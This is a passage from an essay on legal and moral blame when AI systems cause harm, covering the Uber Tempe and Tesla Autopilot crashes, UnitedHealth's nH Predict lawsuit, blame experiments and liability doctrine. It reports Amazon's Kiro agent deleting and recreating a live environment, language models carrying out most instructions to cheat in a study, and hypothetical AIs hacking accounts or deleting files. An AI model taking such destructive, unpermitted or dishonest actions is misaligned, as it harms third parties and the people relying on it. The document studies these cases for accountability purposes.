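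The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so that fell to prosecutors, who charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving a reason. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back. She recommended that an expert first analyse what the driver could have seen, because she doubted the video showed events accurately.

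Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and her lawyer answered that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber, by contrast, had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

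Vasquez was partly to blame, but she still fits Elish's description, because most of the failings the NTSB found were Uber's and she was the only person punished. The changes Uber made afterwards also suggest that the company had been in control. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

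### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida judged a driver who behaved much like Vasquez. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the young couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

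Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame. In August 2025 the jurors gave him 67% of it and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. McGee had already settled. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot accident.

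Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group supporting Tesla, argues that the punitive damages are unlawful. It points out that the claimants tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, while punitive damages in Florida require something close to criminal conduct. It adds that courts should not award them where the manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less at fault than someone else.

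The point about strict liability is serious, but the last argument is more worrying. If courts could never punish a manufacturer when a driver was mostly at fault, then the worse its product was at keeping drivers attentive, the more often it could blame a driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The business lobby U.S. Chamber (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

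Unlike the Arizona prosecutors, the jury could hold the driver mainly responsible and still make the company pay for its part. Civil juries will not always do this. In experiments, people shift some of the fault they first assign to an AI onto the user or the victim, which is known as blame leakage.

### When a company says that a human decided

Companies sometimes point to a human whom no one has yet accused of a mistake, to show that an AI did not make the decision. UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, has done this in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that it used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for older people's care, and that it pressed staff to keep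 patients' stays close to the estimates. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time.

UnitedHealth denies this. It says nH Predict only helps to guide staff, families and care providers, and that the company's medical staff make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told customers that clinical staff and doctors would decide on their claims, so the families can argue that they paid for human judgement and did not get it. The ruling let the families keep seeking evidence but did not settle whether their allegations are true. If they are, the staff who signed the refusals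 had a duty to decide but little freedom to do so.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after choosing to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error, not AI error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for approval before acting by default. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which Amazon said had not affected its cloud services.

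Amazon's answer is better than an autonomy defence, because people control permissions. Its weakness is the word "user", which suggests that one engineer made a mistake. Amazon built and deployed the agent, employed the engineer and ran the system that granted the permissions. It responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone could make such changes to live systems, a rule that an individual engineer could not have introduced.

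### Workers who answer for an AI's decisions

SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study of what it is like to be the human in this position. Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who had regularly used an AI decision-support system for at least three months.

The researchers found three arrangements. In one, the AI assists a professional, such as a doctor, who makes the decision and answers for it. In another, the AI sets a default schedule or allocation, as a manager would, and a worker who departs from it has to justify doing so. In the third, which is the closest to a moral crumple zone, the AI makes a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker explains it to the customer. One finance worker said the system makes the decision but "I'm the person sitting in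 front of the customer". These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, and a way to report facts unavailable to the system, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they could not change or fully understand.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. The researchers chose contrasting cases and did not speak to customers or to the managers who bought the systems. But in July 2026, Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues described a similar finding in Harvard Business Review, from a field study over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Companies expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions that the workers had not made.

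The problem may get worse when agents work in several steps. SmarterArticles also describes a paper in the journal Digital Society on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step of an agent's work. At the print shop, one model might plan the clean-up, another might choose the folders, and an employee might click "approve" on a one-line summary. That click would be the only human act in the record, although it may have had the least influence on the result. The paper is a conceptual framework, so it offers a way to describe the problem but no evidence of how often it occurs.

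In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that many current AI safety methods, including monitoring by users after release, end up "laundering responsibility" onto front-line developers and customers.

Giving every system a named owner is a popular remedy. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who answered, 72% agreed. The organisers then recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles observes that these two recommendations are in tension, since naming someone is much easier than governing a system well. A named owner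 has a reason to ask hard questions about an agent if, like a director, they can switch it off. A clerk without that power will mainly serve as someone to blame when something goes wrong.

### How to check that human review is real

Companies can easily write "a human decided" into a policy, so courts and regulators need facts about how people actually do the job. Four kinds are especially useful.

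| Fact | Suggests real review | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer can read the whole file before deciding | The quota leaves less time than the file takes to read |
| Information | The reviewer sees the underlying records and the case against the AI's answer | The reviewer sees only a score or a recommendation |
| Authority | The reviewer can refuse alone, and others have done so without penalty | Managers set targets for agreement with the AI, or every refusal needs a supervisor |
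| Overrides | Reviewers catch most of the errors that the company knows about | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including obvious errors |

The time a reviewer has for each case is the easiest thing to check. Someone who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If a patient's file takes 15 minutes to read, nobody is reviewing it, even if the policy requires it.

If reviewers override 2% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be right 98% of the time, or the reviewers may not be checking. A company can find out by having a second team decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. If the team's decisions show that the AI was wrong in 10% of the sample, the reviewers are missing at least four out of five errors. The company could also add a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

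Successful appeals are weaker evidence. Even if UnitedHealth's patients did win more than 90% of their appeals, that would not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and may send in new documents. But it would give a careful insurer good reason to ask why its reviewers had not caught those cases the first time.

These checks work better for people at desks than for people in cars. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and full authority to brake, but her job was hard because she had to stay ready for hours for something that almost never happened. For a job like that, an investigator should also ask whether ordinary people can stay ready that long and what the employer did to help them.

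### Operators who deserve the blame

One objection to Elish's concept is that some operators really are negligent, and sympathy for them can become another way of excusing people. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and did their best with the information they had. That is a sensible starting point, but it fits the control room operators at Three Mile Island better than a driver who had a television show playing on her phone.

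Sometimes the machine had little to do with the harm. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Blaming Autopilot would be unfair to Tesla, because the driver took control from it, perhaps by mistake, and was not handed an impossible task at the last moment.

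Two separate judgements help tell these cases apart. One is whether the operator had a fair chance to do better, given what they knew and the time they had. The Three Mile Island operators mostly did not, because their instruments misled them. The Air France pilots had some chance, since they knew how to recover from a stall, but the plane's warnings made that harder. Vasquez and McGee had a good chance to do better and did not take it.

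The other judgement is whether blaming the operator lets somebody with more control escape blame. An operator can deserve blame and still be a moral crumple zone, as Vasquez was. One check is to imagine replacing the operator with another ordinary, competent person and changing nothing else. In Texas that would probably have prevented the death. In Tempe it might have prevented that crash, but Uber had already caught 18 drivers using their phones, so sooner or later another one would have looked down at the wrong moment.

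Punishing the operator can still be worthwhile, because safety drivers who expected their employer to take all the blame would have less reason to watch the road. But drivers can only watch the road, while Uber decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone checked the cameras and whether the emergency brakes were on. Uber had less reason to get those decisions right if a driver would be blamed for them.

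## Experiments on how people assign blame

The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo differed in too many ways to show whether people blame someone less because a machine was driving. Researchers can test this by keeping the harm the same and changing only who or what caused it. Their experiments test whether people are more willing to do something wrong when a machine does it for them, and whether anyone blames them less afterwards. A company that could count on both effects would have a reason to give its most questionable work to an AI agent.

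### Cheating through a machine

The best evidence on willingness comes from 13 experiments published in Nature as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, and nothing stopped them from lying. Everyone saw the same rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

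In the first study, which had 597 participants, one group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The second group wrote a rule for every number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one. The third chose the program's training data from three sets of examples: honest reports, partly inflated ones, or all sixes. The fourth set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

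About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data and 15% among those who set the dial. In a second study, 801 people could decide whether to use the program. About half of those offered it used it, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. A person who cheats by writing rules has to write the lie down, while a person using the dial can ask for profit without telling the program to lie. Deniability doesn't explain everything, because the people who wrote rules also cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

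The 15% figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have scored about 14%. Some participants may also have seen a middle position as a sensible compromise, not a request to lie. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing the numbers that people or their programs reported, and their main findings held. The stakes were tiny, at 25 cents for a complete liar, so the experiment is better evidence about which instructions encourage cheating than about how many managers would cheat for a large bonus.

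People mostly instruct today's AI agents in words. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants were no more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the human. But the models complied much more often. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in a task where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross.

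The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The comparison with humans still matters because an employee who refuses to cheat is a safeguard, which a company loses if it replaces that employee with a model that obeys.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated to a machine, in a game where players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The temptation to use a go-between is older than AI. The same paper cites an experiment in which people asked to share money tended to choose human agents who would give the least away.

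Outside the laboratory, blame depends heavily on the goal a person gives the machine. The print shop's employee made an innocent request for room on a server. But a manager at an insurer could tell an agent to cut the month's payouts by a third without ever asking anyone to reject a valid claim.

### Who else was there to blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested with real money whether such a manager would escape some of the blame. At a German university, 149 people each solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's pay. The delegate was a person in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

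Most participants were generous even after a bad result. They gave an average of €1.30 to someone whose algorithm had failed, compared with €0.85 to someone who had failed without help. When the delegate was human, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants therefore seemed somewhat more forgiving when the failure was an algorithm's, but not when it was a human delegate's.

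The evidence for this is weak. The result for the algorithm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and finding an effect in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. People also did not try to take advantage of the effect. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who expected to do badly at the puzzles delegated most.

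Other researchers have described accidents to people and asked whom they blame. Differences in who else the participants could blame explain much of the apparent disagreement among the results.

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described fatal car crashes to participants. Each car had two drivers, one who drove and one who could override, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies. A machine also received less blame for the same bad driving when a human, rather than a second machine, had failed to correct it (57 versus 68).

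The Tempe crash was of this kind, since both the software and Vasquez failed. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will react too weakly to faulty software in cars controlled jointly by software and a driver, and they suggest that federal law may have to set the safety standards instead.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machines slightly more than humans. Each car had only one driver, human or machine, so participants who read about a machine's mistake had no human driver to blame instead. Participants thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so high expectations of it cannot explain the result. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they have no data to settle whether this is so.

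The questionnaire may also affect whom people blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame owners and what they own, points out that people who see harm look for someone to blame. If a questionnaire offers only one candidate, they may blame that one. People may also fill in facts that the researchers leave out. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues tested 2,647 people, who blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers when the description gave no details of the accident. Their judgement depended crucially on how much effort the driver had made to prevent the accident.

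Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories in which a human and a machine each acted independently, neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

A machine cannot be sued, so for liability, whether people blame it matters less than whether doing so reduces the blame they place on the people behind it. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared the blame given to people who drive or fight themselves with the blame given to people who leave the task to a self-driving car or a robot soldier. Participants placed less blame on those who had handed over the task, but more on the manufacturer and its executives.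 Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found a similar shift, in which participants held a supervisor less responsible for a fully autonomous system than for a supervised one, and held everyone else connected with the system more responsible. In a later experiment by Lima and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people expected both users and developers to pay for harm by a machine, and developers to pay more.

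These results are fairly reassuring for victims, because when people blame one person less, they put more blame on another who can be sued. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a less clear pattern in a survey about surgical robots. Respondents blamed the surgeon in 49% of answers when the surgeon made the decisions, and the manufacturer in 63% when a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, they blamed the surgeon in 40% of answers, the manufacturer in 25% and the hospital, which is the deployer, in 21%. The malfunction probably explains the manufacturer's 63% better than autonomy does.

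In the first story in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), an AI hacks into bank accounts, and the versions differ in how much of the decision the user made. When the user had told the AI to hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. Participants rated the human's blame at 94, higher than the AI's for the same choice.

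Adding other parties mostly helped the user. In one version, the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another version described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. The exact drop is uncertain because the two figures come from separate groups recruited for separate studies, but a lawyer for the user would still have good reason to describe the software in as many parts as possible.

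Taken together with the die-rolling results, these ratings are worrying. People cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the method to the machine, and a user who sets only a goal gets much less blame when the machine chooses a harmful method. The user in Carro and Lagnado's study had an innocent goal, so the leniency was fair. But somebody who finds only "make money" in the log cannot tell an innocent user from one who hoped the AI would cheat.

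### Mock jurors and blame leakage

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany are quite willing to blame a machine, and that they hold a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. These results support Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone when a robot does harm. Feier and colleagues report that after the Tempe crash, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars that had nothing to do with it.

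Real jurors cannot assign any share of the fault to an AI, even if they blame it. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on where the blame goes instead. They recruited 199 people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants first had to pass a test on legal fault, covering reasonable care, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four fictional lawsuits, each over a loss of $100,000.

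One lawsuit is about a fake kidnapping. A fan uses several programs, including an AI tool, to clone an influencer's voice, and posts recordings in which she seems to cry for help. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays without phoning her. In the lawsuit about a weight-loss plan, a man passes an AI's diet on to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend knows he has kidney disease but ignores the AI's warning about it, and the fasting puts him in hospital.

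In the leaked manuscript case, a novelist emails an unpublished book to an editor, who uploads it to an AI for feedback. The AI's maker trains the system on the file, strangers get it to reproduce long passages, and the publisher cancels the contract. The data loss case closely resembles the print shop case. A restaurant owner shares a server with an electronics store, whose owner manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, and the AI deletes old files to make room, most of which belong to the store.

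Nguyen and colleagues wrote their four cases so that the AI company had contributed to the harm in two of them but not in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases. They call this company the deployer, but in all four cases it had also developed the AI. In the data loss case they call the restaurant owner the user, though he gave the AI its access and its task, just as the print shop did. Any fault that participants assigned to him instead of the AI was therefore assigned to someone who was in practice a deployer too.

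Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules that turn shares of fault into money, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

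Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both their cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Counting each participant's answers on each case as one record, participants blamed the AI in 97 of 389 records. They did so much more often in the cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm (40% for the manuscript and 37% for the data loss) than in the kidnapping (16%) or weight-loss plan (10%) cases.

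One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is the autonomy defence. California's AB 316 stops a company from making that argument, but a juror could still think of it unprompted, as this participant did. Another participant gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but noted that the AI could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. Seeing AI as humanlike explains little of this, since participants who thought that the AI systems they use can plan or feel gave the AI hardly more fault than anyone else did.

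Nguyen and colleagues measure blame leakage, the movement of fault from the AI to the victim or user instead of the deployer, in two ways that give very different totals. In the manuscript case, one participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the novelist, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI, and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the participant assigned 25% to the novelist, 30% to the deployer, and 45% to the editor.

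| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim's award on a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| If the deployer had absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| If all three had absorbed it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | | about $88,200 |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer takes over an employee's. Leakage is the change in the victim's share plus the change in the user's. Here those shares rose by 15 and 10 points, so 25 points leaked. That is more than the AI's original 15 because the participant also took 10 points off the deployer. Subtracting the change in the deployer's share from the AI's original share gives the same total: 15 − (−10) = 25.

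The proportional measure assumes only that the three parties' shares should stay in the same ratio, which is how American courts usually divide an insolvent defendant's share. If *a* is the AI's percentage, each party's expected share is its first share multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*). For the novelist, that is 10 × 100/85, or about 11.8%. The novelist ended up 13.2 points above the expected share and the editor 3.8 points above, so about 17 points leaked.

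The awards in the table assume comparative fault. The leak reduced the novelist's award by $15,000 compared with the case where the deployer absorbed everything. The deployer gained even more, since under several liability it would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000. If the editor had no money, the novelist would collect only that $30,000.

Two other participants gave the same first answer to this case but revised it in different ways. One moved all 15 points to the deployer, so nothing leaked. The other gave the three parties 12%, 47% and 41%, which is a leak of 8 points by the absolute measure and none by the proportional one.

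By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%), going only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%), going only to the victim in 10, only to the user in 13, and to both in 3. The proportional count excludes two records that had given the AI all the fault, because they contain no ratio to preserve. Both counts ignore very small shifts.

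The 73% is less serious than it sounds because it includes people who only scaled up their first answer, keeping the victim, the deployer and the user in the same proportions. The 27% is better evidence that people turned against victims and users, and it amounts to about 7% of all 389 records. Some of that may be ordinary second thoughts. The researchers reminded everyone of their earlier answers, but they had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the form. The percentages also show how often fault shifted to victims and users, but not how much of it shifted.

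In the last phase, many participants learned a rule under which one percentage point of fault can decide whether the victim gets nothing, or whether one defendant may have to pay for everything. Few used the rule to change the result, with only 10 of 258 records crossing the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that did not learn the rule. One participant who learned the 50% rule had put the victim's fault at exactly 50%, and lowered it to 49% as "a small adjustment". Nguyen and colleagues base a proposal for joint and several liability partly on how rare such changes were.

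A real trial would be different. These participants were graduates who had signed up for online research, not a cross-section of people called for jury service. They read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and decided alone. In a jury room, the participant who gave the AI 65% might have persuaded the others, or might have reconsidered when somebody asked who had built it. Real verdict forms do not list the AI, and listing it in the first phase may have invited some of the blame. The experiment shows that leakage can happen, but the rate in real juries could be much higher or lower.

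### Blame as a clue to what failed

Blaming an AI can cost a victim money. Some social scientists treat such blame simply as an error and call it scapegoating. On this view, people who blame a computer draw attention away from the more powerful people who designed it or chose to use it. Nissenbaum's bank clerk, for example, protects the bank by blaming the computer.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI cannot be responsible for anything and that organisations can use talk of autonomous decisions as a defence. But they think the scapegoating view leaves out useful evidence. That view dates from a time when programs followed fixed rules and an investigator could trace a failure to a particular bug. Failures of modern AI systems are harder to trace, and the way people blame a system may help investigators decide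 where to look. Killoran and Park sort this blame into three kinds.

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is too opaque, or nobody explained it |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The organisation gave the system authority that people should have kept |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The design, training or use of the system allowed something that people find unacceptable |

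They link each kind to people whom a court could hold liable. Complaints of diminished control, for instance, suggest that the deployer relied too heavily on automation. An example would be the finance worker who had to explain an AI's decisions to customers but could not change them.

This is a sensible way to read complaints, but Killoran and Park do not test whether the kind of blame predicts the kind of failure. People can complain only about what they notice. A patient who doesn't know that an AI read the scan will blame the doctor, and someone baffled by a system that works correctly may blame the system. Complaints can suggest where an investigator should start, but the logs and permissions are better evidence of what happened.

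The participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault blamed it for not checking with anyone. That explanation correctly identified the missing safeguard but spared the company, even though the researchers had told participants that the company could easily have made its AI ask before deleting files. An engineer who read the explanation would know what to fix. But a verdict form records only percentages, and on this participant's first answer the company would have owed the store nothing.

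## Fault placed on the deployer

Jurors would have less room to shift fault from an AI to its victim if the law specified before trial who pays. The most obvious candidate is the deployer. If deployers paid by default, the print shop would owe the photographer for the deleted folders unless it proved a reason to shift the loss. The argument for this rule is that the deployer chose to use the system, gave it access, profits from its work, and is the party the victim can identify.

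The shop could have kept paying someone to tidy the server, but it chose to use an agent. Google similarly chose to put AI answers above its search results, and that choice counted against it in Munich. But some deployers have little choice. If a software company adds an AI assistant to the accounting program that a shop has used for ten years, the owner's only decision may have been to keep using the program rather than learn a new one.

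The premise about access is the strongest. Only the shop could let the agent delete files on its server, and it could have withheld that permission without knowing anything about how the agent works. PocketOS is a harder case because its founder writes that nobody there knew its token could delete anything.

It is fair to make even a careful shop pay for the harm, because the shop profits by saving wages while the photographer saves nothing. But the developer also profits, from the subscription, and some deployers keep only part of the benefit. Herbosch regards systems that mostly benefit people other than the deployer as one of the few kinds of AI that pose a distinct problem for liability law. A diagnostic system mostly benefits a hospital's patients, so a hospital that had to pay for every error might reject a system that would have saved lives.

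The photographer knows the shop's name and address but may not know which laboratory trained the model. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI from the harm and obscure where the problem began. This is a good reason to let the photographer claim against the shop first, but not to make the shop bear the final loss. Holding the deployer liable by default is therefore much fairer if the shop can in turn claim against the software company.

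The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes the harshest version. It would make whoever runs a model liable for everything the model does, under both criminal and civil law, even a private individual running a free model at home. California's AB 316 removes one defense but leaves the victim to prove the rest of the case, so it does not place fault on the deployer by default.

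### Reasonable care with an agent

Without a default, the photographer's main claim is negligence. The shop has to take reasonable care in selecting, limiting and supervising the agent. For example, Whittaker says professionals such as doctors and lawyers may be negligent if they use an unsuitable model, buy one without investigating it, or fail to test its output. For the print shop, reasonable care would probably have meant checking that the agent was suitable for managing files, trying it on copies first, and keeping a backup. The backup, which might have cost a few dollars a month, is the most useful precaution because it works whatever the agent does.

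It is harder to say how much supervision is reasonable. An employee who watched the agent all day could have used that time to tidy the server by hand. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators worried about opaque AI have instinctively turned to human oversight. A judge with the same instinct might give the shop credit for an employee who clicked "approve" and give too little weight to the missing backup.

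The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a professional could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it. A radiologist could therefore face a claim either for relying on a scanner's AI or for leaving it switched off.

### When nobody can tell that the AI is wrong

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, doubts that negligence can settle when a deployer is at fault. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is about tools that advise people, not agents that act. He points out that some AI errors are obvious, such as a car's vision system mistaking a bus for a dog. But suppose a diagnostic tool tells a doctor that a patient has a rare disease the doctor had not considered. The tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so the doctor cannot reject its answer merely because they don't see the pattern. However careful the doctor is, they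 may be unable to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

A court can then judge only the decision to use the tool. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, using it was probably reasonable, and the court cannot blame the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect. Selbst concludes that the choice is between "strict liability or no liability", and he expects courts to avoid strict liability. Suppose wrong diagnoses at a hospital injure 100 patients a year, and 40 of them can prove that a doctor was careless. With the tool, only 60 are injured, but none of them can prove carelessness, so none of them gets compensation.

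Selbst accepts that experience might help people learn how AI systems fail. He describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because those patients sought help sooner and got emergency treatment, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent them home. The researchers noticed because they had built the model so that people could inspect how it made its predictions. A doctor with the same information could be negligent for following the model. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctor would not have known what to think. Selbst also doubts that people will learn enough, because companies keep their test results and errors secret.

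Brian MacKenzie, a retired judge writing for the Justice Speakers Institute, replies that a court needs evidence of human failures and does not have to decode every step inside the machine. This is right in the photographer's case, because the missing backup is an obvious human failure. Agents are easier to deal with here than Selbst's diagnostic tools, because a deployer can limit what an agent does without understanding it. But MacKenzie's reply does not help a victim if the deployer took every sensible precaution, because then there is no human failure to find.

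### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability could cover that victim, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was careful. Schneier, who wants the law to treat AI agents as their deployers' agents, points out that a company must honour contracts its human agents sign. Connecticut lawmakers have already extended this rule to machines. A statute quoted by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did.

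The comparison is less exact for harm to strangers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) begins with the usual legal definition of agency, a consensual relationship in which one person acts for another and under their control, but an AI system cannot consent. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is unclear who the principal is. Lior (2020) discusses the same difficulty in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, an early case for the employment analogy. A legislature could resolve it by naming the deployer as the principal.

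A more basic objection is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong. If a delivery driver has a heart attack without warning and hits a cyclist, the driver has done no wrong, so the employer is not vicariously liable. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) applies this to machines. It argues that an AI system, like a cow, has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one, and an instruction to follow the law would not require anything of it.

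O'Keefe would solve the problem by giving AI agents legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He accepts that courts could use this test for vicarious liability, but expects it to become harder to apply as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or talking to hundreds of people at once.

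Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts can judge AI by objective standards, without asking what it intended. Courts already hold a clumsy driver to the standard of a reasonable one, whatever the driver was thinking. When courts do consider a person's state of mind, they often do so to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for threats understood how threatening their words were, because a stricter rule might deter lawful speech. An AI system has no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care.

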